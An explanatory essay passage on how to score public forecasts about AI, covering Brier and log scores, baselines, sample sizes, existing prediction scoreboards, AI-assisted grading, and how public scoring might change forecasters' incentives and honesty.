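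The grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* records a $500,000 grant in March 2016 for Tetlock's work, including this project, which he called the Alpha Pundit Challenge. Open Philanthropy thought it speculative, partly because Tetlock had little time to spend on it. It also published a forecast, giving a 50% chance that the project would convert at least five more vague predictions into numbers by the end of the year. (That forecast scores 0.25 whatever happened.)

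### Rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they say what they believe. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose a forecaster earns the probability they gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 70% earns 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If they say 100% instead, they expect 0.70. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, note that the best strategy under this rule is always to say 0% or 100%.

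The Brier score removes that temptation. If the forecaster believes the chance is *p* but publishes *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is due to chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is a penalty for publishing anything other than *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for publishing 70% and 0.30 for publishing 100%.

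The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. The table uses the earlier example of forecasters who predict a crash in AI shares every January, when a crash comes once in ten years.

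| Chance of a crash, stated every January | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.58 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0% | 0.10 | Infinite |

If a forecaster rules out a crash that then happens, the Brier score gives a limited penalty, but the log score gives an infinite one that no later success can offset. An infinite penalty seems right for a forecaster who typed "0%" into a form but harsh for a columnist who wrote "never", which a panel of readers then converted to 0%. The Brier score is therefore safer for forecasts that someone else has translated into probabilities.

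Kučinskas and colleagues find that people have trouble interpreting Brier scores, and propose the Brier Index, which is 100% × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50% gives an index of 50%, perfect foresight gives 100%, and superforecasters scored 70.6% on one standard test. The index differs from the percentage of correct calls. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but has an index of only 51%.

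They also say that the index is proper, because a better Brier score always gives a better index. A reader correctly objected in the comments that with one question, the index is the same as the rule from the start of this discussion, which rewards people for saying 100%. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows, so the index works well for reporting a long record but is a bad way to reward somebody for a short one.

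### Compared with what?

A raw score means little until we know how hard the questions were. One remedy is to measure skill, the share of a baseline's error that the forecaster eliminates:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, uses a baseline of always saying 50%. Superforecasters scored 0.081 on its questions, achieving 68% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

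The coin-flip baseline, which gives every event a 50% chance, is too easy to beat when most answers are "no". Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues wrote 1,499 questions about late 2025 for *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), and only 29% of the events happened. Somebody who knew only that figure could answer 29% every time and get a Brier score of 0.21, a skill of 17% against the coin. The AI model Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, a skill of 46% against the coin but 35% against the 29% rule. For the same reason, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cautions against comparing Brier scores between sets of questions in which different shares of events happened. Many AI questions concern rising numbers. The fairest simple baseline for those is that the trend will continue, a rule that most participants in the 2022 tournament failed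 to beat.

Scores can vary far more between questions than between forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) analyses the Brier scores of seven AI models and attributes 85.2% of the variation to the question and 0.5% to the model. The 0.5% figure is shaky because it rests on so few models, and people probably differ more than those models did. But a pundit's average score would depend heavily on the choice of questions.

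Statisticians can adjust for this if forecasters share enough questions. *An IRT forecasting model* borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. Bastani and colleagues use a simpler adjustment, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out as a formula:

adjusted score = raw score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

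Suppose Ana scores 0.25 on questions where a typical forecaster scores 0.30, and Ben scores 0.08 on questions where a typical forecaster scores 0.05. Ben's raw score is much better. If the average difficulty is 0.15, Ana's adjusted score is 0.10 and Ben's is 0.18, so Ana is the better forecaster.

Metaculus uses another method, the peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the forecaster's probability for what happened and the geometric mean of the others' probabilities, and higher is better. (A geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.) Suppose an AI commentator gives a 30% chance to an event and everyone else gives it 10%. If it happens, the commentator gains 100 × ln(0.30/0.10) = 110 points. If not, the commentator loses 25. The bold forecast gains points on average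 if the true chance is above about 19%. This rewards boldness fairly, because the forecaster gains on average only if the consensus was further from the truth.

All these comparisons need someone else's forecast on the same question, and there may be none for a columnist's claim. AI may be able to supply one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. Hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI could give a probability for any pundit's claim on the day it appeared. The date matters because a model asked years later may already have access to the answer. Alexander adds that researchers still need to find out how well AI does on less standard questions, such as what would happen if some other event occurred.

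### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a commentator makes yes-or-no calls on questions that are as likely to go one way as the other, and gets 60% of them right. Telling this person from someone who guesses takes about 150 calls. The usual formula is

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 153

Using 1.645 limits the chance of mistaking a guesser for a skilled forecaster to 5%, and using 0.842 gives the skilled forecaster an 80% chance of passing. The scorer would set a pass mark of about 87 correct answers out of 153. A guesser gets 76 or 77 right on average and reaches 87 about one time in 20, while the skilled forecaster averages 92.

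The number of calls needed depends mostly on the size of the gap in accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time needs only about 37 calls to stand out, while someone who is right 55% of the time needs about 620. This explains why published estimates disagree. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, while FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

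Scoring probabilities instead of right and wrong calls doesn't remove the effect of luck. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation in which one forecaster knows the true chance of every event and others see it with random errors. In contests of 50 questions, the forecaster with the largest errors beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with errors half as large beat the perfect one 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time.

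By the same kind of arithmetic, it would take a great many essays to settle Tetlock's comparison of Summers with the superforecasters. If the true chance were always 72%, showing that 72% was a better forecast than 85% would take about 300 independent questions.

The 150 calls must also be independent. By the formula for correlated errors from the discussion of recent forecasts, 150 calls whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as nine independent calls, and even an infinite number would provide only as much as ten. A commentator who makes 150 predictions about benchmark scores therefore falls far short of the requirement, because the errors in those predictions are correlated.

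Small samples have distorted one ranking of pundits. *How Accurate Is Your Pundit?* (Wheaton, 2011) praises the Hamilton College study but points out that its score ignored the number of predictions. The columnist Kathleen Parker, who got four right out of six, scored 6.7, ahead of the politician Nancy Pelosi, who got 20 right out of 27 and scored 6.2. Coin flips would do at least as well as Parker 34% of the time and at least as well as Pelosi 1% of the time.

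Good Authority, a political science website, published a proposal for opinion writers to make one scored forecast a week, or about 50 a year. At that rate, it would take three years to identify a forecaster who is right 60% of the time.

### Forecasters who supply their own numbers

Much of this work would be unnecessary if forecasters stated their own dates and probabilities. Tetlock (2015) says in *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class I* that a rational pundit would choose to be vague in a world full of surprises. There are several proposals for getting precise claims from forecasters anyway.

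Robin Hanson has argued since around 1990 that people who disagree about facts should bet on them. In a market for such bets, the price is a public estimate of the probability, and anyone who knows better can make money by correcting it. The winnings and losses also form a track record that the loser can't explain away. Gwern, in *Prediction market*, quotes a much older version of the idea from Immanuel Kant. In Kant's example, a man who seems completely certain of his belief will bet one ducat on it but not ten.

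Long Bets, a website started by the Long Now Foundation in 2002, applies this to distant questions. People publish predictions under their own names, with their reasons, and anyone can challenge them to a bet. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity. The first bet was between Kurzweil and Kapor on the Turing test, and they had to agree on detailed rules for the test. Ng's claim has no such rules.

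A bet is still a poor basis for a score. At equal stakes, Kurzweil's side of the bet shows only that he thought he had a better than 50% chance of winning. A loss would give him a Brier score of 0.30 if he had put that chance at 55%, and 0.98 if he had put it at 99%. People also choose which bets to make, and few make as many as 150.

Tetlock also proposed what he called adversarial collaboration tournaments, which Open Philanthropy funded too. Experts on both sides of a polarised question would write the forecasting questions together and then answer them. This would suit the dispute between AI enthusiasts and sceptics, since neither side could later complain that the other had chosen the questions. Each side would also have to say what it expects to happen soon that the other doesn't.

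Standing panels can collect forecasts without a dispute to prompt them. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its LEAP panel to run for three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth round repeated a question from the first, held in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Any changes in panelists' views are therefore on record and don't have to be reconstructed from memory.

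LEAP also provides a dated consensus, which scorers need to judge whether a public figure's claim was bold at the time. But the panel answers the institute's questions, which are rarely the ones pundits argue about. Many of those questions concern 2030 or 2040, so nobody can score the answers for years.

### Four scoreboards

The existing scoreboards for public AI forecasts report very different success rates.

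| Scoreboard | Which claims it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | About ten of its own predictions a year | 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69 (48% hits) |
| HN Predictions | Every checkable forecast in 670 forum threads, on all subjects | 41% of 5,807 graded forecasts came true |
| AI Forecast Ledger | "The loudest public predictions about AI" | 1 hit out of 5 settled (20%), September 2026 |
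| The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions | Failed and open predictions only | No hits possible |

The same forecaster could produce all four results, so they don't show that the State of AI team forecasts better than Hacker News commenters, or that famous people are worst of all. A perfectly calibrated forecaster might make 60 safe predictions, each with a 90% chance of coming true, and 40 bold ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, a scoreboard of all 100 would show 62% coming true, and one that took only the bold predictions, because those made the news, would show 20%. An archive of failures would show only failures, and a website that looked for comments that had predicted the latest news would show only hits.

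The AI Forecast Ledger has too few forecasts to support any conclusion. One hit in five is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The ledger lists six more forecasts as open, including three marked "on track".

HN Predictions has a large sample but grades some claims too early. A forecast that something will happen by 2029 can come true at any time, but it can't fail until 2029 is over. The site has already graded 169 of the 4,045 predictions due that year, and 162 of those 169 came true. Leaving out all predictions due in 2026 or later lowers the share that came true from 41% to 39%. The error is small because the site has so many older forecasts. A new scoreboard that graded the same way would make forecasters look much too accurate for its first few years. Claims that something *won't* happen have the opposite problem, since they can fail early but can't succeed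 until the deadline.

The State of AI team grades its own predictions, but it publishes the wording, the verdict and a reason for each one, so outsiders can check. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a few generous hits:

- The team predicted in 2021 that a small model would match the best image-recognition result with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model that earned the hit "almost matched" the result, at 89.53% against 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters.
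- The team predicted in 2023 that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The next report broadened this to "acquires or builds" and counted a hit, partly because Altman was reportedly raising huge sums. The State of AI Report says that it never edits the original wording of a prediction, though it does disclose this change.

Turning both into misses would lower the hit rate only from 48% to 45%. Other grades were strict. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Asian chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. It counted this as a miss a year later, although chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022. So generous grading explains little of the gap between the scoreboards, but the choice of claims could explain all of it.

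A single average can also hide differences between subjects. If partial hits count as half, the State of AI team scored highest on what AI companies would do, at 75%, and lowest on investment and geopolitics, at 38% each. Investment and geopolitics had only four forecasts each, so the gap could be luck. But *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reports the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 post, where the technical forecasts held up and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more to the future of AI from now on. If so, a good record of forecasting benchmark results would be a poor guide to whose forecasts to trust.

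### Letting AI do the grading

Bosse and colleagues found that careful grading by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI's help. At that rate, their 1,499 questions would have taken one person about 325 hours. They used AI agents instead. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties.

An expert then checked 100 of the grades and found four errors, which implies an error rate of roughly 2% to 10%. Two were mistakes about whether the event had happened. In the other two, the AI graded questions it should have cancelled because the agreed source had never published the data. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have cancelled any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept the short extracts in Google's search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. Using several copies of one model also helps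 less than it seems to, because identical copies probably share some of their mistakes. Two copies with the same instructions disagreed on 70 questions, but each disagreed with a third copy, which had different instructions, on about 100.

A few grading errors can greatly worsen a log score. Suppose a forecaster says 99% on each of 100 questions and is right 99 times, for an average log score of 0.056. If the grader wrongly marks two of the correct answers as misses, the average rises to 0.148, more than two and a half times as bad. The Brier score roughly triples, from 0.01 to 0.03, but is still excellent.

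Those questions had careful resolution criteria, and public claims seldom do. AI's accuracy also varies with the kind of question. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a Chainlink Labs study in which an older model, GPT-4o, settled 1,660 bets from the prediction market Polymarket. The model got 99.7% of the sports questions right. It did much worse when it had to work out which of two events came first, or when the answer was hard to find, as in a question about how often Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally. Newer models are probably better at both. Questions about timing matter a great deal for AI forecasts, because so many misses involve arguments about whether something happened before the deadline.

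The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried a looser kind of grading in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025). He had ChatGPT read 930 discussions from December 2015 and give the commenters letter grades for how well their remarks had held up, which took about an hour and cost about $58. His instructions did not define a prediction or say what earned an A, so a commenter could do well by sounding sensible about something that turned out to matter, without having forecast anything. The model also had information about the outcomes before it read the comments, so hindsight could make a lucky remark look like insight. The method is a cheap way to find commenters whose records deserve a closer look, but a high grade alone does not show that someone forecasts well.

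Checking one AI's verdict with another doesn't help if the criteria are wrong. Two models from different companies independently confirmed the AI Forecast Ledger's verdict on Hinton, although the site had graded him on radiologists' jobs and not on how well AI reads scans.

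## Would public scores change what forecasters say?

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But most people on a leaderboard want to rank first, and that can recreate the winner-take-all contest in which Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecasters exaggerate.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two people forecasting one event. The first thinks it has an 80% chance of happening, and the second thinks 90%. If both publish what they believe, the first forecaster gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By publishing 95% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, raising the expected chance of winning to 80%.

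With dates, a much smaller distortion is enough to improve a forecaster's chance of winning. Suppose three people think an AI milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2050, and the closest guess wins. If all three say 2040, each has a one-in-three chance. Someone who switches to 2039 wins if the milestone arrives before the middle of that year, which has a 47.5% chance of happening. Switching to 2030 instead would cut the chance of winning to 25%.

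Real competitors think this way. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs one on the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A leaderboard for AI forecasts would be even more tempting to game, because so many AI questions depend on the same thing. If 20 questions all depend on how fast AI improves, the winner in a fast year will be someone who put nearly 100% on rapid progress every time, and in a slow year someone who put nearly 0%. A forecaster who honestly reports 70% will finish in the middle either way.

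### Giving the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no fixed rule for choosing a winner can always make honesty the best strategy. A fixed rule has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to the published number will make no difference to who wins. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With *n* forecasters and one event, each person's chance is

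1/*n* + 1/*n* × (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

The table applies this to the 80% forecaster, whose rival honestly publishes 90%.

| Forecast published | Chance of topping a leaderboard | Lottery chance if the event happens | Lottery chance if it doesn't | Average lottery chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |
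| 100% | 80% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% |

The averages use the forecaster's own belief that the event has an 80% chance. Honest forecasting now does best on average, but only by a small margin. The lottery is also close to a coin toss, so it often gives the prize to the worse forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no other method that rewards honesty is better at picking the more accurate of two forecasters on a single event.

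The better forecaster is more likely to win if the organisers ask more questions, hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If one of two forecasters has an average Brier score 0.05 better than the other's, that person wins each lottery 52.5% of the time, and takes the prize about 69% of the time after 100 independent questions and 94% after 1,000. But this version guarantees honesty only if forecasters learn nothing about one question from news about another, which is plainly false of AI. Drawing one question at random and holding a single lottery on it keeps people honest even when the questions are linked, but then the best forecaster's chance of winning can never exceed 2/*n* with *n* forecasters, or 2% with 100.

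A bigger obstacle is that public forecasters mostly compete for attention, and nobody can make readers give it out by lottery. The penalty for exaggerating is also small. In the table, claiming certainty lowers a forecaster's chance at the prize by two percentage points, and a headline could easily be worth more than that. It seems more practical to publish each person's score and its margin of error without naming a winner. Readers would rank the forecasters anyway, but those who care about the score itself would still have a reason to be honest.

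### When exaggeration helps the crowd

According to Witkowski and colleagues' summary, competition improves the average of many forecasts in the model from *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013).

The contest example with a 2050 consensus and equally precise signals shows how this can happen. Suppose the true date is 2030. Errors in individual signals cancel out across a large crowd, so honest forecasts average 2040 and contestants' forecasts average 2037.6. The contestants' average is closer to the truth because they give the consensus less weight.

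This helps only people who average many forecasts. Someone who follows a single commentator gets a less accurate forecast when that commentator exaggerates. Witkowski and colleagues add that modern ways of combining forecasts consistently beat a simple average and can make good use of honest forecasts.

### Named and anonymous economists

If forecasters change what they say when their names are public, anonymity should reverse the change. Dean Croushore, an economist who wrote an introduction to the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey in 1993, thought anonymity would let people take extreme positions they believed in. The drawback he saw was that nobody in the survey can claim credit for a good forecast or be held accountable for a bad one.

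The evidence is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004 in *Business Week*'s survey, which named its forecasters. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.13 for an honest forecaster. That looks like exaggeration, although overconfidence would produce the same result. Tom Stark's 1997 study, *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, also suggests that names matter, because forecasters in that anonymous survey did not grow bolder with age, unlike those Lamont had studied in the *Business Week* survey. But Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more widely spread in the anonymous survey, when they should have been less spread if naming forecasters makes them exaggerate.

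Perhaps the named economists were shading their forecasts, or the two panels contained different people. The comparison may also mean very little, because people in the industry told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send both surveys the same number. Preparing a second forecast is a nuisance, and the editor of the anonymous survey might notice a discrepancy. Marinovic and colleagues suggest matching each person's answers across the surveys. A similar test for AI could ask commentators privately for the probabilities behind their public claims, though people who exaggerate in public would have the same reason to repeat the exaggeration in private.

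### What fact-checking does to politicians

Nobody has run an experiment on scoring pundits, but researchers have tested something similar on politicians. *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) studied 1,169 state legislators before the November 2012 election, in nine US states that had a branch of PolitiFact. PolitiFact rates politicians' statements from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

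The researchers randomly divided the legislators into three groups. One group received three letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election, with two "Pants on Fire" ratings as examples. Another received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, to check whether feeling watched was enough to change behaviour. The third received nothing.

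PolitiFact or the news media challenged the accuracy of 5 of the roughly 390 legislators who got the warning (1.3%) and 22 of the other 779 (2.8%). The warning therefore seems to have halved the rate. But about 11 of the warned legislators would have been challenged at the others' rate, so the effect is about six people. The *p*-value of .028 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about .056, just above the usual cut-off of .05. PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during the study, so most false statements probably escaped notice.

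A speaker at the University of Macau (2023) described a similar experiment on legislators' Twitter posts around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial. The experiment produced only limited evidence that the treatment made the posts more accurate.

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, tested real fact-checks instead of warnings. They collected the public statements of 55 Italian members of parliament over 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, the organisation Pagella Politica published a check of one false statement by a randomly chosen politician and tagged that person on Twitter. The ten politicians then made fewer false statements, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted for up to eight weeks. Only ten politicians were checked, but when the researchers reran the analysis 1,100 times as if other eligible politicians had been checked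 instead, they never found an effect as large.

The politicians made fewer statements overall rather than replacing false ones with true ones, and a larger share of what they said was too vague to check. Nyhan and Reifler found no drop in how much their legislators said, but concede that the legislators may have made fewer specific claims.

Fact-checks should affect politicians more than scores would affect long-range AI forecasters. Pagella Politica could publish its verdict the following Monday, whereas a scorer has to wait until 2035 to grade a forecast for 2035. Politicians also answer to voters and party leaders, while a newsletter writer answers mainly to subscribers who already like the predictions. The shift to vaguer statements would probably carry over better to forecasters, because a date is easier to leave out than a fact, and Zitron has already stopped giving most of his dates.

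### Who would take part?

Many people will accept scores if they have no reputation to lose. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* studies two seasons of a forecasting tournament in which more than 2,400 participants forecast 261 events. The organisers ranked them by Brier score or by their earnings in a prediction market. An unknown forecaster who does well in a tournament like this gains a credential.

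Famous forecasters already have the audience that a good score might bring, so they have more to lose. Tetlock's experts wanted anonymity, and Musk did not take up Marcus's million-dollar bet. Brooks grades himself in public, but most of his AI predictions are cautious.

In principle, readers could push forecasters to take part by assuming that anyone who refuses has a bad record. The best of those who refused would then gain by joining, which would make the rest look worse, and so on until only the worst forecasters still refused. But this requires readers to notice who has refused. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, most participants who could pay to check an adviser never did so, even with money at stake.

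Putting the record in front of people may work better than expecting them to look for it. In three studies of false claims about abortion, an issue on which Americans have strong loyalties, *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) found that fact-checks lowered people's opinions of the politicians who had spread the claims. The people in these studies had just seen the correction. An editor could get some of the same effect by printing a forecaster's record next to each new forecast, though a newsletter writer has no editor to insist on it.

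### Questions that nobody can score yet

Public scores would lead forecasters who want a good record to spend their time on questions with quick, clear answers, such as whether an AI model will reach 90% on a benchmark by June. They would spend less time on whether AI will leave most people better off, which is far more important but nearly impossible to score.

Defenders of scoring can reply that large claims usually imply smaller ones that can be checked sooner. Someone who expects AI to replace most office workers by 2035 should expect some sign of it in hiring by 2029, and readers learn something if that person won't name one. This reply is good for claims about the next decade but weaker for claims about 2100, because in the 2022 tournament people's accuracy on short-term questions had no meaningful correlation with their views of long-term risk.

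### The 5% catastrophe

Suppose a forecaster says every year that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next 12 months. A year without a catastrophe doesn't prove the forecaster wrong, since they thought that was 95% likely. It would take 59 such years in a row to get a record that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring if the forecasts were right.

The Brier score is fair to this person. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 in each quiet year, almost as good as the perfect 0 for someone who said the risk was zero. But the Brier score hardly penalizes people who dismiss a small risk that is real. If the true chance is 5%, saying 0.1% worsens the expected score by only 0.0024, while saying 60% about a fair coin toss worsens it by 0.01. Under the log score, the same errors worsen the expected score by 0.148 and 0.020, so dismissing the risk is about seven times worse than misjudging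 the coin.

For warnings about catastrophe, then, the log score is the better choice. But Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a contest can't both make honesty the best strategy and favour forecasters in order of their log scores, because a log score has no worst possible value. A scoreboard without a prize avoids this problem.

### Warnings that work

Warnings are often meant to change the outcome, which makes them hard to score. A researcher might say in January that hackers using AI have a 40% chance of shutting down a country's bank payments that year. If the banks respond by fixing the security flaw and no shutdown happens, the researcher scores 0.16, while a rival who said 10% gets a better score of 0.01.

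The researcher could have avoided this by publishing two forecasts: 40% if the banks do nothing, and 10% if they fix the flaw. The scorer would count only the forecast whose condition came true, so the researcher would also score 0.01. But nobody would then learn whether the 40% was right, unless banks in a similar country ignored the same flaw. Forecasters also have to publish the conditions in advance. Otherwise anyone whose prediction of disaster failed could claim to have prevented it.

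### Silence and vagueness

Scores might also deter people from making useful early predictions, just as fear of losing their jobs seems to make junior stock analysts cautious. The Italian evidence is mildly reassuring, because politicians who had been fact-checked made no fewer true statements. But repeating a true fact takes less nerve than predicting something that colleagues think absurd.

A proper score rewards an early forecast that is closer to the truth than the consensus, but only over many questions. If everyone else gives an event a 2% chance and a researcher correctly gives it 15%, the event still doesn't happen 85% of the time, and in those cases the consensus scores better. An employer who judged the researcher on one year's results would be encouraging researchers to keep such forecasts to themselves.

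Code numbers like those in the Philadelphia survey could be a partial remedy. A young researcher could build a record under a number and attach a name to it later. But if researchers could choose whether to reveal themselves, mostly the good records would come out, the same selective memory that scoring was supposed to correct. So they would have to agree at the start to a date when their names become public.

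Commentators who are vague enough escape scoring altogether. Scorers could publish the number of skipped claims alongside each score. Mattozzi and colleagues used software to separate checkable statements from the rest, so the counting is feasible. A commentator with 12 scored predictions and 140 unscorable ones would look quite different from one with 100 scored and 10 unscorable, even if their Brier scores were the same. The number might influence an editor deciding whom to quote, but it probably wouldn't bother a reader who thinks the vague predictions have already come true.
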